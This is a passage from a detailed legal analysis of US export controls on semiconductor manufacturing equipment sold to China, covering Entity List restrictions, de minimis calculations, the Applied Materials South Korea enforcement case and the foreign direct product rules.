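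BIS generally treats each building as a separate factory, so a company can buy parts freely for a building that makes older chips even if another building on the same site faces restrictions. But if a bridge or tunnel connects the buildings, BIS treats them as one, and the exporter needs a licence for both. The exporter can avoid this by getting a written opinion from BIS that the chips made in the building in question aren't advanced-node. Another red flag is an order from an apparently older factory for equipment designed for advanced-node production.

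Several companies asked BIS to publish a list of the advanced factories. They pointed out that two exporters could investigate the same factory and reach different conclusions, and that a cautious company might give up a legal sale. BIS said it also generally preferred to name factories and would add more to the Entity List. But no list would be complete, so exporters would still have to investigate.

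One commenter wanted much stricter controls because Chinese chip factories might resell part or all of a production line to a company making military products. BIS acknowledged the risk but replied that such transfers already need US authorisation and that equipment exporters typically have staff on site. The second point is less reassuring for subsystems, since a company that sells only a generator is less likely to have anyone in the factory.

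### The temporary licence for parts made in China

Toolmakers from the United States and its partners have some of their parts made in China, where production costs are lower. The October 2022 rule stopped American companies from freely sending Chinese workshops the items needed to make those parts. BIS at first sent individual companies authorisation letters valid for a year. In October 2023 it issued a temporary general licence, which companies can use without applying if they meet its conditions.

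The workshop in China must be developing or producing the parts, components or equipment at the direction of a company headquartered in the United States or in Country Group A:5 or A:6, which include Japan, Germany, Switzerland, South Korea and Taiwan. The directing company must not be majority-owned by a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country. Anyone who gives or acts on such directions must keep records of them. BIS expected the record-keeping requirement to affect only 11 companies, which suggests it had a few large toolmakers in mind.

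The licence originally covered only items controlled solely for anti-terrorism reasons. In December 2024 BIS extended it to some of the equipment that it was adding to the control list in the same rule, including all of 3B994 and selected items in 3B993. The licence lifts only the restriction on toolmaking in China. It doesn't permit shipments to a workshop on the Entity List or remove a licence requirement based on an item's classification. A Chinese toolmaker also can't use it to get parts for its own machines.

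The wording leaves some doubt about whether the licence covers generators. It applies to ECCNs that are "controlled on the CCL only for AT reasons", which describes 3B991, but the brackets that follow list only 3A991 and 3B992. If that list is complete, a 3B991 generator doesn't qualify. BIS refers to anti-terrorism items in general when it explains the licence, so the omission may well be a drafting mistake. A company with a lot of business at stake would benefit from getting BIS's view in writing.

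BIS meant the licence to give toolmakers time to find suppliers outside China or to apply for individual licences. Commenters had warned that the restriction would encourage companies to replace American parts with foreign ones or, if they couldn't, to move their supply chains out of China. BIS agreed that some companies might leave China, and noted that they had other reasons to consider it, such as the theft of intellectual property.

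The licence was due to expire at the end of 2025, but the December 2024 rule extended it to 31 December 2026. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in BIS's November 2026 rule does not include a further extension. Unless BIS extends the licence again, American companies will need individual licences from January 2027 to send listed items to these workshops. BIS would presume denial for Chinese-owned workshops, even those that make parts only for an American toolmaker, but would presume approval for workshops owned by companies from the United States or a partner country.

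### Buyers on the Entity List

Each entry on the Entity List sets out which items need a licence, usually everything subject to the EAR, and how BIS will treat applications. The exporter has to check every party to the sale, because the restriction also applies if the listed company is only the purchaser or an intermediary.

In December 2024 BIS added 140 organisations to the list, most of them Chinese. They include the toolmakers Naura, Piotech and SiCarrier, and the Shanghai subsidiary of ACM Research, which makes machines for cleaning wafers. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's best-known maker of lithography machines, had been on the list since December 2022. BIS did not add AMEC, one of China's largest makers of etch tools, in December 2024.

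BIS says it added some organisations to make it harder for them to produce chipmaking equipment, and others to hinder the development or production of advanced-node chips. It reserved the Footnote 5 mark for organisations that support, or could support, advanced-node chipmaking in China. It gave the mark mainly to chip producers and research centres, including companies in the group of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Chinese toolmakers in general did not receive it.

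The Footnote 5 mark mainly concerns foreign-made goods, so it matters less for a generator shipped from the United States, which usually needs a licence for any buyer on the Entity List. However, the provision on advanced-node factories in section 744.23 does not apply to Footnote 5 entities, because the Entity List already requires a licence for them.

BIS also created a licence exception in December 2024 for listed factories that don't currently make advanced-node chips. Only one factory was eligible at first. A supplier can send it many less sensitive items, including a 3B991 generator, after giving BIS 45 days' notice. But the factory can't use the generator to repair an etch tool in a more tightly controlled category, such as 3B993, even if it already owns the tool. The supplier must also report each installation of equipment and confirm every year that the factory isn't using the equipment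 to make advanced-node chips. BIS expected about 306 advance notices a year.

### Companies owned by listed ones

A company on the Entity List may own subsidiaries that aren't on it. BIS has traditionally treated a legally separate subsidiary as unlisted, although the connection is a reason for the exporter to be careful. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. The rule adds listed companies' holdings together, so if one listed toolmaker owned 30 per cent of a parts workshop and another owned 20 per cent, the workshop would face the same restrictions as its owners.

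BIS suspended the rule in November of that year, and the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) presented the latest extension as part of the trade truce between the two countries. During the suspension, an American company can supply an unlisted subsidiary of a listed toolmaker on the same terms as any other unlisted buyer, as long as the parts won't go on to the parent. If the suspension expires, these sales will need licences again, even for EAR99 parts.

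Some of the BIS red flags from December 2024 apply to similar cases whatever happens to the Affiliates Rule. One is a new customer whose senior managers or leading engineers overlap with those of a listed company. Another is a new customer that asks for a part designed for a former customer now on the list. In either case, the new company may have taken over the listed company's work, and the exporter has to investigate before selling to it.

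### Four shipments of one generator

Suppose an American company has four possible buyers in China for the same generator. Only the first buyer is on the Entity List, and BIS hasn't written to the company about any of them. The table shows whether the company needs a licence to sell to each buyer under the rules in force in early December 2026, depending on how the generator is classified.

| Buyer | EAR99 generator | 3B991 generator |
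|---|---|---|
| Listed Chinese toolmaker | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Unlisted Chinese toolmaker | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| Chinese workshop making components for a US toolmaker | No licence needed | Licence needed, unless the temporary general licence applies |
| Chinese factory known to make only older chips | No licence needed | No licence needed |

The listed toolmaker might be Naura. Because Naura is on the Entity List, the seller would need a licence whatever the generator's classification or planned use, even if Naura wanted it for a machine unrelated to chips. The seller would also need a licence to sell through an unlisted distributor if it knew that the generator would end up with Naura.

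Whether a generator sold to an unlisted toolmaker needs a licence depends on its classification. A 3B991 generator for a new etch tool needs one, and BIS presumes denial unless there is an unrestricted foreign equivalent, in which case it reviews the application case by case. An EAR99 generator needs no licence, though it would have needed one under the October 2022 text. An American company could therefore sell its generator to any unlisted Chinese toolmaker without a licence by establishing that the generator also powers an EAR99 industrial machine that is in production, since this can release it from 3B991.

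The workshop puts the generator into power units it builds for an American etch tool. If the power units fall under one of the chipmaking ECCNs as "specially designed" components, the 3B991 generator needs authorisation. If the temporary general licence covers 3B991, it would provide that authorisation until the end of 2026. If the workshop also supplies a Chinese toolmaker, the American company can't use the temporary licence for generators meant for that work.

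The older factory wants the generator to replace one that burned out in a working etch tool. The toolmaking provision doesn't apply because the tool is already finished, nor does the provision on advanced-node factories, because the exporter knows what the factory makes. If the exporter weren't sure, it would need a licence for the 3B991 generator but not for the EAR99 one. If the etch tool needed the faster-pulsing version, which is made only for a 3B001 tool, the exporter would generally need a licence because of that version's classification, however old the factory's chips were.

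## When US parts bring a foreign tool under US law: the de minimis rule

When a Japanese toolmaker builds an American generator into an etch tool, the de minimis rule is based on the share of the machine's value that comes from certain US content. If that share is above a threshold, the whole machine is subject to the EAR, including its Swiss valves and Japanese chamber. At or below the threshold, the machine is outside the EAR unless a foreign direct product rule applies.

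### The formula and its thresholds

BIS's *Part 734*, the part of the regulations on US export jurisdiction, sets out the calculation:

US share = (value of controlled US-origin content ÷ value of the foreign-made item) × 100

| Threshold | When it applies |
|---|---|
| 25 per cent | Shipments to most countries, including China |
| 10 per cent | Shipments to the few countries under the strictest US restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea |
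| 0 per cent | Special cases, including some chipmaking equipment |

The share of controlled US content has to exceed the threshold, so a machine with exactly 25 per cent can go to China without coming under the EAR, unless it is one of the special cases.

The rule uses the fair market price of the US content in the country where the toolmaker builds the machine, and the fair market price of the machine where the toolmaker sells it. These are usually the prices the toolmaker and its customer actually pay. But if an American company sells generators cheaply to its own Japanese subsidiary, the subsidiary has to use the price an unrelated Japanese customer would pay. A company can't reduce the values through depreciation either. The hours that engineers in Japan spend on the machine affect the calculation only through the machine's price.

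A toolmaker can skip the calculation if the finished machine wouldn't need a licence anyway. For example, a 3B991 etch tool doesn't need a licence to go to a Chinese factory that makes only older chips and isn't on the Entity List, so its US share is irrelevant. The share matters if the tool is in a more tightly controlled category or the buyer is on the list.

### Which American parts count

BIS counts a US-origin part as "controlled" content only if the part, as the toolmaker received it, would itself need a licence to go to the machine's destination. An American part that could go to China without a licence adds nothing to the controlled US share of a machine bound for China, even if it is the most expensive part.

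*Subject to the EAR* (2021), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, gives the example of a German router that sells for $1,000 in China. The router contains a $200 American chip classified under 3A001, several American chips under 3A991 and an American power supply under EAR99. Only the 3A001 chip would need a licence for China. The controlled US share is therefore 20 per cent, so the router is not subject to the EAR under the 25 per cent rule, however much the other American parts cost.

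Most of the 3B991 and EAR99 goods in a chipmaking tool therefore don't count toward the de minimis limit. BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* describe the permitted amount of both kinds of content as "unlimited" except in shipments to a few embargoed or terrorism-listed countries. The rule is far stricter for those countries. DLA Piper explained in 2021 that a company sending a foreign-made aircraft to Syria had to count even its American carpet.

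A part that needs a licence only because of the buyer or the end use doesn't count as controlled content, because BIS tells exporters not to use part 744 of the EAR, which contains both the Entity List and section 744.23, to identify such content. For example, an EAR99 generator needs a licence if it is shipped alone to a company on the Entity List, but it doesn't count as controlled content in a machine for the same company. As a result, a toolmaker can usually calculate a single US share for China instead of one for each Chinese customer.

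A toolmaker should count parts controlled only under section 742.4, which is the source of the China licence requirement for some 3B001 equipment. BIS refers exporters to the country chart and the embargo rules in part 746 but does not mention section 742.4. This omission could suggest that such parts don't count, but that reading is weak because the general test is whether the part would need a licence for the destination, and BIS excludes only part 744.

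For a machine going to China, US content that needs a licence exception counts towards the de minimis threshold. DLA Piper says that a company can leave out content that could travel under a published licence exception, but the current regulation names only one, License Exception GBS, which doesn't cover China.

The US part must also be "incorporated" in the foreign machine. BIS (2008) clarified that this means the part must be essential to the machine's functioning, customarily included in its sale, and exported with it. The generator inside an etch tool meets all three conditions. American drawings that the toolmaker used to design the tool don't count as incorporated, though they may matter under the foreign direct product rules.

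A toolmaker can treat American control software as part of the machine if the software is configured for the machine, ships with it, and is either EAR99 or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. The toolmaker must assess other software separately. If it later sends the Chinese factory a standalone update to the American software, the update is subject to the EAR, even if the original machine was not.

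### The Japanese etch tool at 8 and 30 per cent

American parts make up 8 per cent of the hypothetical Japanese tool's $5 million price. Even if all of them were controlled, the tool would be well below the 25 per cent threshold for China. To exceed it, the tool would need more than $1.25 million of controlled American content.

Suppose the toolmaker redesigns the tool around more powerful American generators and matching networks, which cost $1.4 million. It keeps the $100,000 of American flow controllers, which are EAR99, and the tool's price stays at $5 million. American parts now make up 30 per cent of the price, but whether the tool is subject to the EAR depends on how the generators and matching networks are classified.

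| Classification of the generators and matching networks | Controlled US content | US share | Subject to the EAR under the 25 per cent rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAR99 | None | 0% | No |
| 3B991, controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons | None | 0% | No |
| 3B001, as components "specially designed" for a listed etch tool | $1.4 million | 28% | Yes |

The first two results are the same even if the buyer is on the Entity List. In the third case, a 3B001 tool would generally need a licence for China. BIS exempts many Japanese exporters from the licence requirements it introduced in December 2024, but the exemption does not cover a tool that is subject to the EAR under the ordinary 25 per cent rule.

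The toolmaker could avoid this by replacing $150,000 of the American equipment with German equipment, which would cut the US share to exactly 25 per cent. Charging a genuine market price of $5.6 million for the same tool would have the same effect. A toolmaker near the threshold therefore has a reason to buy fewer American parts, but doesn't have to remove them all.

A change in classification can have a much larger effect. If the American supplier starts selling the same generators and matching networks for use in an older 3B991 tool that is in production, they may no longer count as "specially designed" for the 3B001 tool. If so, the US share of the Japanese tool would fall from 28 per cent to zero without any change to the tool or its price. The toolmaker may not know where else the supplier's products are used, so it depends on the supplier for this information.

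Some parts count toward the US share for reasons unrelated to chipmaking. American pressure gauges in ECCN 2B230, for example, count because they need a licence for China. If the toolmaker added $10,000 of them, the US share would rise by only 0.2 percentage points.

### American parts inside Swiss and German subsystems

The toolmaker may also buy a foreign subsystem that contains American parts, such as a German generator with an American circuit board. Under what BIS calls the "second incorporation principle", the toolmaker can sometimes leave those parts out of its own calculation.

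DLA Piper quotes the September 2009 BIS opinion on this principle. The German company must first build the American parts into a "discrete product", here the finished generator. When the Japanese toolmaker then builds the generator into its etch tool, it doesn't count the American parts inside the generator. The principle doesn't apply to an American generator that the toolmaker buys directly, because that generator is incorporated abroad only once.

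BIS gives two signs that a product is discrete: the buyer purchased it at arm's length, and the seller regularly sells it by itself, including as a replacement part. A standard vacuum valve from a Swiss catalogue has a good chance of showing both. A custom power unit is harder to qualify as discrete, because BIS treats the buyer's involvement in designing the product or choosing its parts as evidence that it was never a finished product in its own right. Subsystem makers often adapt their products to a particular tool, so toolmakers can't assume that everything they buy is discrete.

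BIS gave the example of an aircraft maker, which often can't tell how much American content is in the foreign avionics it buys. A toolmaker that buys thousands of foreign parts has the same problem, and the principle spares it from tracing every American component in them. But DLA Piper warns that an affiliate's product may not count as discrete if the company buying it knows what is inside.

The principle comes from an advisory opinion, not from the text of the regulations. BIS's public list, *Advisory Opinions*, still included the opinion in August 2026.

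It also applies only after the second incorporation. Suppose a Swiss valve costs $10,000 and contains $3,000 of controlled American electronics. If the Swiss company sends a replacement valve directly to China, the US share is 30 per cent and the valve is subject to the EAR. If the Japanese toolmaker instead buys the valve as a discrete product and installs it in an etch tool, the electronics do not count toward the tool's US share.

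### Chipmaking equipment with no minimum

Some equipment has a de minimis threshold of zero, so it is subject to the EAR however small its share of US content. Three of these zero thresholds apply to chipmaking equipment, and BIS added two of them in December 2024.

| Provision | Equipment | Destination or use | US-origin chip required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 734.4(a)(3) | Certain lithography machines in 3B993 | Developing or producing advanced-node logic chips | No |
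| Section 734.4(a)(8) | More sensitive etch, deposition, lithography and other tools in 3B001, and some equipment in 3B002 | Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, whoever the buyer is | Yes |
| Section 734.4(a)(9) | Other equipment in Category 3B | A Footnote 5 entity, or a factory in Macau or a D:5 country if the exporter knows it will use the equipment to produce advanced-node logic or DRAM chips | Yes |

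Lithography machines project circuit patterns onto the wafer. Section 734.4(a)(3) covers one class of them, which use an argon fluoride laser and a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The zero threshold doesn't apply if the country that first exports the machine has it on its own control list. Japan has listed such machines since July 2023 and the Netherlands since September 2024. Dutch and Japanese companies make these machines, so the provision currently has little effect on exports from those two countries. The provision doesn't apply to etch tools.

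The two provisions from December 2024 apply to an etch tool only if it contains a US-origin chip "specified under" Category 3, 4 or 5 of the control list. These categories cover electronics, computers, and telecommunications and information security. The chip can be anywhere in the tool, and its value doesn't matter. A $5 chip in a $5 million tool meets this condition, even though it makes up only 0.0001 per cent of the tool's price.

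An American generator therefore doesn't trigger these provisions merely because it is American. If all its chips come from Taiwan, it contributes no US-origin chip. A Swiss valve with one listed American chip on its circuit board does, even though the valve itself is foreign. (Chips made abroad with US tools can bring a machine under the EAR by another route, the foreign direct product rules.)

An ordinary American chip classified under 3A991 can go to China without a licence, so it doesn't count towards the 25 per cent threshold. But 3A991 is an entry in Category 3, so one such chip is enough to trigger the two new provisions as they are worded. An EAR99 chip doesn't trigger them, because it has no entry on the list.

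A toolmaker could object that another section of the EAR, 734.3, still describes the zero-threshold rules as applying to machines with "controlled" US-origin parts, which would exclude a 3A991 chip. The objection has some basis in the text, but it fits poorly with BIS's purpose. BIS added the provisions so that foreign tools with US-origin chips would face the same controls as those covered by the new foreign direct product rules. Those rules can cover a tool because it contains a chip made in a foreign plant. Without the zero thresholds, a toolmaker might have escaped US law by using a chip made in Texas instead of one made in Taiwan with American machines. Relying on the narrower reading would be a considerable risk for a toolmaker.

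The second incorporation principle raises a similar doubt. Under the 2009 opinion, a toolmaker can exclude American components inside a discrete foreign product from its "de minimis calculations". But with a zero threshold there is no percentage to calculate, and the only test is whether the tool "contains" a listed US-origin chip. A tool with an American chip inside its Swiss valve contains that chip in the ordinary sense of the word, so the opinion may not protect the toolmaker here. BIS's explanation of the December 2024 rule also referred, oddly, to equipment "incorporated in" a US-origin chip, but the current text has dropped those words.

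Section 734.4(a)(9) originally applied only to sales to Footnote 5 entities. It now also covers sales to unlisted factories if the exporter knows that the equipment will help produce advanced-node logic or DRAM chips. The extension does not cover factories that make only advanced NAND chips. *Updates on Semiconductor Controls*, a set of BIS slides by Monroy, Chamberlain and colleagues, links the extension to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

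The January 2025 rule also widened the definition of an advanced-node DRAM chip, which brings more DRAM factories under the controls. According to Monroy and colleagues, it raised the limit on memory-cell size to 0.0026 square micrometres and lowered the density threshold to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. A chip also counts if it has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias (vertical electrical connections through the chip).

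If the hypothetical Japanese tool is an etch tool classified under 3B001 and contains a listed American chip, section 734.4(a)(8) could apply to its sale to any factory in China, even one that makes only older chips. But the provision doesn't apply when BIS excuses the exporter from the corresponding licence requirement, as it does for most exporters in Japan. The ordinary 25 per cent rule would then apply.

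If the tool falls under 3B991 and contains the same chip, section 734.4(a)(9) applies only when the tool is going to a Footnote 5 entity or to a factory that the toolmaker knows will use it to make advanced logic or DRAM chips. The section would not apply if a Chinese toolmaker without the Footnote 5 mark, such as Naura, wanted the tool for its own development work. The 25 per cent rule would then decide whether the tool came under US law, unless a foreign direct product rule applied.

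### Parts shipped loose

These thresholds don't apply to an American part shipped by itself, because the part stays subject to the EAR wherever it is. For example, an American generator that has been stored in Osaka for two years is still subject to the EAR.

Suppose the Japanese toolmaker wants to sell Naura a tool that falls under 3B991 and contains $300,000 of American generators and matching networks, all EAR99. Suppose also that no foreign direct product rule applies. The toolmaker can send the tool without a US licence because it has no controlled US content. But the toolmaker needs a licence to send a replacement generator from its stock in Japan, even if it is physically identical to the one inside the tool, because the replacement is a US-origin item and Naura is on the Entity List.

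Packing the replacement generator in the same crate as the tool probably wouldn't make it count as incorporated. The test for incorporation requires a part to be essential to the tool's functioning, and the spare isn't, because the tool already has a working generator. The spare would fail the test even though it would leave Japan with the tool, and even if the toolmaker could show that its customers usually buy one.

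The supplier of a German replacement generator would calculate the US share of the generator's value, not the etch tool's, so a small amount of controlled American content could more easily exceed 25 per cent.

Companies therefore have a strong incentive to ship American parts inside a foreign machine. The de minimis rule applies only if the machine really is foreign-made, which was the question in BIS's case against Applied Materials.

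### The ion implanters assembled in South Korea

Applied Materials makes ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into a wafer to change how its silicon conducts electricity. It built the main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts. The outer enclosure and the unit that loads wafers came from Asia and went to Chinese customers through Singapore. Nearly all the American modules were classified under 3B991, so the company could ship them to most Chinese factories without a licence.

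The Chinese chipmaker SMIC was a customer of Applied Materials. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, Applied began planning in spring 2020 to move part of its production for some customers to South Korea because it expected new US restrictions. On 25 September, BIS told Applied that it needed a licence to supply SMIC with certain goods, including 3B991 items. The next day, a manager told employees that "we need to go into hyper drive" on Korea. In December, BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, which extended the licence requirement to everything subject to the EAR.

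The company called its new process "dual-build". After SMIC placed an order, workers in Massachusetts partly built the modules and sent them to Korea, typically with all the remaining parts, including those originally from other countries. Workers in Korea finished and tested most of the modules, and the company's Korean subsidiary sent them to SMIC. One type, the facilities module for high-current machines, was only stored in Korea before going on to China.

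Applied Materials applied for licences to ship directly from Massachusetts but didn't wait for them. It expected to lose $112 million to $150 million a year in implanter sales if SMIC turned to foreign competitors. BIS identified 54 unlicensed shipments between March 2021 and June 2022, worth about $118.5 million, and two attempted shipments worth about $3.9 million each, for a total of $126,250,150. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026) ranks the resulting penalty among the largest BIS has imposed.

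The compliance staff applied the "substantial transformation" test from import law, relying heavily on labour hours. They decided that the modules were Korean, so they treated them as not subject to the EAR under the de minimis rule.

If the modules had been foreign-made, the de minimis rule would have strongly favoured the company., The 3B991 classification alone doesn't trigger a licence requirement for China, and Entity List restrictions don't count when calculating the controlled US share. That share could therefore have been zero, even though nearly everything in the modules came from Massachusetts. The result depended almost entirely on whether the modules were American or Korean.

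BIS decided that the equipment was of US origin. Production had started in the United States in response to an order from SMIC, and virtually all the parts came from there. In BIS's view, the Korean work didn't create a foreign machine containing American parts, so the company was reexporting US-origin goods and should never have applied the de minimis calculation. BIS added that labour costs affect neither that calculation nor whether an item is of US origin.

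The order doesn't prevent toolmakers from using American parts in foreign machines. BIS expressly accepts that companies can build controlled US parts into foreign-made products and then apply the de minimis rule. The hypothetical Japanese toolmaker's case is very different from sending an American machine abroad in pieces, because the company designs its own tool and builds it in Japan, and more than 90 per cent of the tool's value comes from non-American sources.

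BIS's conclusion is convincing on these facts, especially for the modules that only spent time in storage, but it leaves less extreme cases uncertain. BIS relied on several facts together, including the existing order from SMIC, the start of production in Massachusetts and the fact that almost no parts were shipped to Korea from elsewhere. It also emphasised that the company had created the process for a single restricted customer, though a company's motive wouldn't ordinarily determine where a machine was made. BIS did not say how many non-American parts, or how much production abroad, would have been enough to make the machines foreign-made. Applied Materials admitted the conduct and settled, so no court examined the reasoning.

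Suppose an American toolmaker builds etch tools in Malaysia for customers worldwide, using a chamber from Massachusetts and most other parts from Asian suppliers. These tools look much more like foreign-made goods than the Korean modules did. If half the parts came from the United States, it would be less clear whether the tools were foreign-made. The 25 per cent threshold can't settle that question, because the calculation applies only to machines already treated as foreign-made and may leave out most of their American content. Even a BIS classification or advisory opinion may not settle it, since under section 734.3 companies can't rely on either as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR.

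## When a chip inside a part brings it under US law: the foreign direct product rules

Suppose the Japanese toolmaker replaces every American part in its etch tool with a Japanese or European one. The tool's controlled US content falls to zero, and no US-origin chip remains to trigger the special thresholds. The tool may still be subject to the EAR if, for example, one of its Swiss valves contains a chip that a plant in Taiwan made with an American machine.

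A foreign direct product rule can bring a foreign-made item under the EAR because of the technology, software or machinery used to produce it. The rule sets no minimum percentage of US content, so it can apply even to an item that contains nothing from the United States. In *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained*, a column for Japanese exporters, Hamamoto (2026) says the most common blind spot among Japanese manufacturers is the belief that avoiding US parts is enough to stay outside the EAR.

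### Products of US technology

A "direct product" is something made directly from particular technology or software. Technology here means know-how, such as design drawings and production instructions. If a German company builds a machine from American drawings, the machine is a direct product of US technology. The rules can also apply to the goods that machine makes, if the machine is a "major component" of a plant. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* defines a major component as equipment essential to producing an item, including testing equipment.

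Hamamoto points out that even a machine built in Japan counts if it is itself a direct product of the specified US technology. US law may therefore reach goods made in a chip plant full of Japanese machines.

BIS gathered its foreign direct product rules into section 734.9 in February 2022. Before that, they were split between a general prohibition and a footnote to the Entity List. Federal Register (2022) explains that the new location makes clear that the rules determine whether a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR. There are now eleven rules. One of the best known dates from 2020 and mainly concerns Huawei and its affiliates, which are marked with Footnote 1 on the Entity List. It applies however the product is classified, and BIS has confirmed that it covers any item made with the relevant equipment, not only wafers and chips. Sensors made in Germany could therefore lead to a US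 penalty for Bosch.

Each rule discussed below has one test for the product and another for its destination or buyer. The second test is met only if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, the facts about the destination or buyer. The product test has no knowledge requirement, so an honest mistake about how a chip was made doesn't put a tool outside US jurisdiction.

### The two rules of December 2024

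The equipment rule, section 734.9(k), applies to a short list of advanced tools bound for Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, regardless of who the buyer is or what kind of chips it makes. The list consists of the etch and deposition tools and some of the lithography and cleaning machines in 3B001, plus a few other items.

The Footnote 5 rule, section 734.9(e)(3), covers many more kinds of equipment but only certain buyers. BIS applied Footnote 5 to 16 entities when it created the designation, including the chipmakers SwaySure and JHICC, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Hamamoto still counted 16 in October 2026. The suspended Affiliates Rule would add companies at least half owned by these entities.

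In January 2025 BIS extended the Footnote 5 rule to factories without a Footnote 5 mark if they are in Macau or a D:5 country and make advanced-node logic or DRAM chips. The buyer only has to be located at such a factory. The wording doesn't separately require that the particular tool will help make the advanced chips.

| | Equipment rule | Footnote 5 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-made goods covered | The more sensitive tools in 3B001, and one group in 3B002 | Most other goods in 3B001 and 3B002; also 3B903, 3B991, 3B992, 3B993 and 3B994, with a few exceptions |
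| Destination or buyer | Anyone in Macau or a D:5 country | A Footnote 5 entity, or an entity at a factory in Macau or a D:5 country that makes advanced-node logic or DRAM chips |

The two lists don't overlap. If a Footnote 5 entity in China orders an advanced 3B001 etch tool, the equipment rule applies because of the destination. If it orders an older 3B991 etch tool, the Footnote 5 rule applies because of the buyer. Both rules cover only physical goods, so neither would bring a software update written in Japan under the EAR.

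The rule also applies when the direct customer isn't a Footnote 5 entity, if the exporter knows that a listed item will go into a part, component or machine that such an entity has ordered. For example, the Chinese toolmaker Naura has no Footnote 5 mark. If a Swiss company sold Naura a 3B991 valve knowing that it would go into an etch tool for one of SMIC's marked affiliates, the valve would meet the buyer test. A similar valve sold for Naura's general stock might not meet it.

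### Technology, plant and contents

An item on either list still needs a connection to US technology. There are three possible connections, and any one of them is enough.

An item meets the technology test if it is itself a direct product of specified technology or software that is subject to the EAR. For the equipment rule, these are mainly know-how and software for developing or producing the tools on the short list, in ECCNs 3E992 and 3D992 (E stands for technology and D for software). If the Japanese company designed its 3B001 etch chamber from American drawings in 3E992, the tool meets the test even though the drawings never leave Japan. The Footnote 5 rule has a longer list, which includes know-how for the older machines in 3B991 and 3B992. Both lists contain only chipmaking entries, so using an ordinary American drafting program wouldn't be enough.

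The plant test covers an item made in a factory outside the United States if the whole factory, or a major component of it, is a direct product of specified US-origin technology or software. For an etch tool, the relevant factory is the toolmaker's own. An American lathe in the workshop doesn't count, because the technology for lathes is in a different category of the control list. An American inspection machine might count if the toolmaker has to use it to check test wafers before a new tool can ship, because BIS's definition of a major component includes testing equipment that is essential to production.

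The contents test, new in December 2024, applies if the item contains a commodity from a foreign plant of this kind. Friedman and O'Casey (2024), in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, call it an extension of how such rules traditionally worked. Previously the item itself had to come from the relevant technology or plant, but now one component from such a plant can be enough.

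For the Japanese tool, the connection could run as follows:

1. An American company develops an etch machine using its own US-origin technology.
2. A chip plant in Taiwan installs the machine and needs it to make a simple controller chip.
3. A Swiss company puts the chip on the circuit board of a vacuum valve.
4. The Japanese toolmaker builds the valve into its own etch tool and sells the tool to a factory in China.

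The American machine in Taiwan doesn't have to be advanced. The specified technology includes know-how for machines in 3B991 and 3B992, which can usually go to China without a licence. The chip's price, function and classification don't matter either. Buying the chip inside a finished valve doesn't help the toolmaker, because the second incorporation principle is part of the de minimis rule, not the foreign direct product rules.

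BIS added that producing a chip includes assembling, testing and packaging it as well as fabricating it on the wafer. A chip fabricated entirely on machines free of US technology could therefore meet the contents test if a plant in Malaysia tested it on an American machine.

The contents test is in one respect stricter than the zero de minimis thresholds it accompanies, because the chip doesn't need to be on the control list. An EAR99 chip made in Taiwan with American machines can bring a tool under the EAR, but an equivalent chip made wholly in the United States would not. BIS probably didn't intend this difference, since it wanted the two sets of provisions to match.

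### Red Flag 26

A toolmaker rarely knows which machines its suppliers' suppliers used to make a chip. BIS addressed this with Red Flag 26, which applies when a foreign-made item fits one of the listed 3B descriptions and contains at least one integrated circuit. These facts raise a red flag that the item meets the product test of the relevant rule, and the exporter has to resolve it before going ahead.

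BIS based the flag partly on its assessment of supply-chain data. It found that certain types of US-origin tools, or foreign tools subject to the EAR, are so common in chip plants that one can presume any chip was made with at least one of them. BIS gave no figures when it explained the flag, but the presumption is plausible. American companies are among the largest suppliers of etch, deposition and inspection machines, and a machine counts even if it is older or was used only to test or package the chip.

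The law firm Blank Rome (2024) reads the rule as covering items that contain any integrated circuit, wherever it was made. Friedman and O'Casey say only that a foreign tool is "likely" to meet the product test if it contains a chip made with US-designed equipment. The more cautious reading fits the text better, because a red flag is a reason to investigate, and whether the rule covers a tool still depends on how the chip was made. In practice, though, few toolmakers will be able to prove that a machine containing a chip falls outside the rule.

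To rebut the presumption, a supplier would have to trace every chip in the item, including those in bought-in subsystems, because a single untraceable chip from a distributor could leave the flag unresolved. For each chip, it would need evidence about the plants that fabricated, packaged and tested it. Knowing who made the machines in those plants wouldn't be enough, because a Japanese or Dutch machine may be a direct product of US technology. Hamamoto advises companies to assume that leading American equipment meets the condition and to ask Japanese and European machine makers about theirs.

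Removing the chips would clear the flag, but the rule might still apply. The contents test covers any "commodity" from a relevant plant, and a separate power transistor isn't an integrated circuit but may come from the same production line as one. An exporter that knew this couldn't safely assume that a part without chips was outside the rule.

BIS also publishes an optional model certificate that suppliers can give their customers, but it doesn't regard the certificate as sufficient by itself. The certificate is also of limited use for rebutting the presumption. In the wording republished by CustomsMobile, an authorised official states that the supplier's goods "are subject to the EAR" if a later transaction meets the conditions of a foreign direct product rule. A toolmaker trying to stay outside the rules needs the opposite statement, and a chipmaker has little reason to risk signing one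 for a cheap controller chip.

In January 2025 BIS said it expects an exporter that can't resolve a red flag to request an advisory opinion or apply for a licence. An advisory opinion has limited value here because the question is whether the item is subject to the EAR. The January 2025 rule also confirmed that BIS can notify a company directly that particular foreign-made items are subject to the EAR. The notice may be oral at first, with a written version to follow within two working days. Companies have to comply with the rules even if they have received no notice.

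Most toolmakers will find it easier to assume their chips meet the test and focus on whether the item is on one of the lists and who will receive it, since they can answer those questions more reliably.

### Goods outside the listed entries

Both rules cover an item only if it fits one of the listed 3B descriptions, whatever chips it contains. BIS states this expressly for the Footnote 5 rule. A chip inside the item establishes only the item's connection to US technology.

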